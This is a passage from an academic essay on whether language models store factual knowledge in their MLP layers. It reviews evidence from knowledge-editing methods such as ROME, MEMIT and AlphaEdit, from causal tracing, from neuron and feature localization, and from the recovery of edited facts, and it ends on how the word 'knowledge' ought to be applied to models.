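Step 3 is plausible because Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by tracing, which locates the hidden states that carry a fact. To test this step, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. If an edit rewrites the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

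The tracing result did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Yet ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

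The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. That comparison is a slightly weak test of tracing, because edits succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. More convincing are the other experiments, in which Hase and colleagues tried erasing facts, strengthening them and other variants, with four editing methods. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have added much more, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

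They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others. If so, step 3 is false, because the edit adds a competing answer and leaves the old fact where it was. The new answer's failures then wouldn't show how the model stored the old one. The experiments cover only short English prompts and two models, neither larger than GPT-J's 6 billion parameters.

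Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had made the model more truthful by adjusting 16 heads whose activity distinguished true answers from false ones. The same kind of adjustment worked far less well on 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible adjustment at each location, random heads often did as well. They then adjusted 24 heads one at a time, and five of them worked as well as finetuning the whole model. Truthfulness is a general tendency, not a single fact, so the experiment only illustrates how a successful intervention can mislead.

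Niu and colleagues, who cite Hase and colleagues' results with approval, could reply that this objection weakens their opponents' case more than their own. Successful editing was a major reason for thinking that MLP layers store facts, and that reason fails if researchers can install an answer somewhere the model doesn't store the fact. The reply is fair, but it means giving up step 3, because it leaves nobody, including Niu and colleagues, with good evidence from editing about what MLP layers store.

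### What small edits do to the rest of the model

An edit may also fail because it damages the model around it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, explains how a small change to the weights could do this. Across many inputs, a model's hidden states vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. If n inputs give a direction the singular value σ, the typical size of the states along it is σ/√n. An edit that moves a state by c along that direction therefore produces a relative change of

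R = √n |c| / σ.

Suppose the state's typical size is 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another. An edit that moves the state by 0.05 along both shifts it by 0.5% of its typical size in the first direction and 500% in the second. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was about four million times the smallest.

This matters only if later layers use the quiet directions, and the paper doesn't claim these directions carry meaning. Larger relative changes went with lower reliability for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but the correlation for AlphaEdit was weak and not significant (−0.20). Both distortion and damage tend to grow as edits accumulate, so they could correlate even if neither caused the other. The paper presents the theory as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

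Its test results are more reliable. The researchers let the edited models write freely and had a larger model judge the answers. The table shows scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, including scores for portability to related questions. SCR retrieves the new facts as text and puts them in the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged.

| Method | Reliability, one edit | Portability, one edit | Locality, one edit | Reliability, many edits | Portability, many edits | Locality, many edits |
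|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 46.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

The original model scores only 15.5 on locality, so the score can't simply measure whether answers stayed the same, and the other rows should be compared with 15.5. After a long series of edits with AlphaEdit, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5 on reliability, 8.4 on locality and 8.6 on portability.

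The gap between SCR and the other methods counts against the tools, because the same network could do much more with a new fact given as text. But the paper overstates the harm when it says that parameter editing consistently damages a model's core abilities, because AlphaEdit left this model's mathematics scores almost unchanged after 100 edits. Elsewhere the paper says that its findings are no reason to reject parameter editing altogether.

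Accumulated damage doesn't explain Niu and colleagues' results. ROME's edits scored at least 96% on the edited prompts in their tests, so the models were still working. The table also shows that ROME's portability is low after a single edit. Damage explains why long series of edits fail so badly, but the failure of edits to spread to related facts needs another explanation, such as the way ROME ties the new answer to the subject's name.

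### What a failed edit shows about the fact it replaced

Even if researchers could show that an edit overwrites the stored fact, the failed tests would still be tests of the new fact. When an edited model gives Rome as Canada's capital but can't complete "Rome is the capital of", it has failed on a fact that someone has just inserted. It may have done much better on the fact about Ottawa, which appeared many times in its training data. To apply the result to ordinary facts, Niu and colleagues need to assume that the model stores edited and ordinary facts in the same way. The better results of document training suggest that how a model learns a fact matters a lot.

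Niu and colleagues have a good reply here. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as Canada's capital but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. If the original model had used one representation of the fact for both sentences, overwriting it should have changed both. So the original model must have stored this ordinary fact at least twice, once for each direction. This fits the finding that models usually can't reverse facts they have read in only one order.

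But the reply holds only if the edit overwrote something, and Hase and colleagues' results make that doubtful. If the edit only suppressed the old answer whenever the prompt began with "Canada", a single stored fact could have survived and produced the other sentence.

Better evidence would come from facts that nobody has edited. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for the neurons behind such facts, using several wordings of each one. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found with more than one wording, divided by the number found with any. If the search finds ten neurons for a fact, but only one of them with more than one wording, the score is 0.1.

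In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had overlap scores below the cut-off with all three search methods Chen and colleagues tried, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on where they put the cut-off. But even the facts above it averaged less than 0.2 in Llama 3, so overlap generally seems to be low.

They then tried to erase facts by disabling the neurons they had found for one wording. For the less consistent facts in Llama 3, erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. For the more consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Disabling the neurons for all the wordings of a less consistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but cut locality from 0.90 to 0.50 and roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are associated with the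 question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use.

This supports step 2 for ordinary facts, but only if neurons are the right place to look. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, ran a version of Dai and colleagues' search on the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 prompts. Eight neurons were each selected for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were unrelated. Switching off the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh infers that these neurons control how strongly the model uses information that attention has already supplied and store no facts themselves.

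The rise of 8 points is odd, because a neuron's score should equal the probability lost when that neuron alone is switched off. The neurons may interact, or the two versions of the search may differ. Balogh also takes the result to mean that ROME changes this kind of control rather than stored facts. But he studied only the last layer of a model with 124 million parameters, whereas ROME edits middle layers, and he accepts earlier evidence that MLPs in middle layers promote correct answers.

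*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) studies the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the hidden states, instead of neurons. Removing the features found just after an MLP lowered the probability of the right answer about 1.9 times as much as removing knowledge neurons did. With a single feature, the effect was about three times as large. So a fact could depend on a stable feature even if the neurons involved change with the wording. If the same features appeared across rewordings, Chen and colleagues' results would be evidence against treating neurons as the unit of storage, but not against stable storage.

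### Can a network know what none of its layers knows?

One could accept the whole argument and still say that the model knows the capital of Canada, because Niu and colleagues' conclusion is about MLP layers. They recommend studying attention and how the layers work together. We say that a person knows a fact, not that a part of their brain does, and we could likewise attribute knowledge to a whole network rather than to its layers.

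Most of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues collected attribute belief or knowledge to the model M, not to one of its parts. Sartwell, whose account informs belief-plus, says that "no belief stands in isolation", because something counts as a belief only within a system of beliefs. If he is right, it was a mistake to expect a single layer to contain knowledge. Williamson's account may be an exception, because Fierro and colleagues read it as saying that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". Niu and colleagues' argument would count against the view that the MLP layers are that bank. Fierro and colleagues say they are not aware of anyone having identified such a component.

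Niu and colleagues can reply that they tested the whole model, which gave Rome as Canada's capital and then called Ottawa the capital of Canada. Attributing the knowledge to the network instead of the layer doesn't remove that contradiction. This reply seems right for edited facts but is much weaker for ordinary ones, because the same networks usually handle familiar facts more consistently.

Fierro and colleagues also noticed a double standard in research on editing. Researchers often decide that a model knows an ordinary fact because it completes one sentence correctly, but they expect it to get an edited fact right even when the sentence is reworded. Most successful edits would count as known by the easier standard if they were true, and some ordinary facts would also fail the harder one.

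### Old facts survive while new ones fail to spread

Evidence about old facts and evidence about new ones seem to point in opposite directions. Old facts are hard to remove. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a Llama 3 8B model edited to name a different US president returned to its original answer when the prompt also contained the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Held-out facts also come back after many kinds of unlearning.

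The added question names Joe Biden, so the model might have copied the name. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tries a more general way to recover old facts. Its method, MEMENTO, learns an addition to the prompt that steers an edited model back to its original answers without changing any weights. The addition can be ordinary text, and the paper describes it as reusable. If the same text restores facts that weren't used to train it, the answers can't have come from the text, so they must still have been in the model.

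New facts seem much easier to remove. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* describes another method, One Mask, that reverses edits to several facts by applying a single mask to a small share of the edited weights. It also cites evidence that edited information is concentrated in a few dominant directions of the edited matrix. An edit that can be removed this way looks like a patch on top of the model's other contents. We would expect this if, as Liu and colleagues suggest, editing targets the position that most easily steers the output.

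So the old facts look more like knowledge than the new ones do. But some of this evidence gets counted twice. When a model edited to make Hartford the capital of Spain answers the Picasso question with "Madrid", that answer shows both that the old fact survived and that the new one failed to spread. Both would happen if the edit changed only one of the routes the model uses to reach an answer. The relearning results are more independent evidence that old facts survive, because unlearning often doesn't add a competing answer.

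The case of Mrs. T shows that survival isn't enough for knowledge either. If a fact comes back after retraining, that shows only that the model had stored it. The Picasso answer is better evidence of knowledge, because the model uses Madrid as a step towards answering a different question.

The model also learned the two facts very differently, since pretraining presents a familiar fact in many documents, while ROME fits a new one to a single prompt. A fairer comparison would match the two facts on how often and in how many forms they were presented to the model. Plausible facts taught through varied documents show much less of the disadvantage, which suggests that a good part of the asymmetry comes from how the model learned the fact.

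### Drop the word, keep it for the whole model, or use it by degrees

Niu and colleagues want to discuss models without what they call "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning". This is reasonable, because if a researcher says that a model knows where the Space Needle is, people will expect the model to draw the obvious conclusions, and the tests show that it may not. Terms like "stored associations" or "expression patterns" don't create that expectation.

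But "patterns of token expression" describes some of the results poorly. Facts that Slocum and colleagues taught a model in English documents affected its answers in Arabic and Korean, where the words are different. Models can also use ordinary facts as steps in written reasoning about questions they have never seen. A pattern abstract enough to cover several languages and many kinds of question does most of what a fact was supposed to do, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it.

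Applying the word "knowledge" only to the whole model avoids the search for a layer or neuron that knows things. It also helps explain editing failures, since an edit can change one part of a network and leave the whole inconsistent. But it's hard to decide how consistent the whole has to be. If an edited model names Hartford when asked for Spain's capital and Madrid when asked for the capital of Picasso's country, it isn't clear which city it believes is the capital. Under a strict rule against contradictions, it would believe neither, but the platypus example shows that the same rule would also exclude some ordinary facts.

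Treating "knowledge" as a matter of degree, and reporting a separate result for each property, describes such cases better. For instance, a ROME edit usually holds when the prompt is mildly reworded but rarely when the relation is reversed. Stich's example of his son and E = mc² suggests that ordinary belief works somewhat like this too.

An obvious objection to treating knowledge as a matter of degree is that "knows that" is normally yes-or-no. People say that one person knows Paris better than another, but hardly ever that one person knows better than another that Paris is in France. A list of scores can also leave the question unanswered, unless the researcher says in advance which properties matter and how well an ordinary fact scores on each.

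This approach can be combined with keeping the word "knowledge" for the whole model. The model knows or fails to know a fact, and the scores describe how closely that fact functions as a known fact would. This combination fits the evidence better than dropping the word, because the tests find large differences between facts in the same model, and "token expression patterns" would apply equally to all of them. It doesn't support the claim that an MLP layer contains knowledge. To support that claim, researchers would need to find something in the layer that stays the same when an ordinary fact is reworded or reversed, and show that changing it changes the model's answers for every version of the fact.
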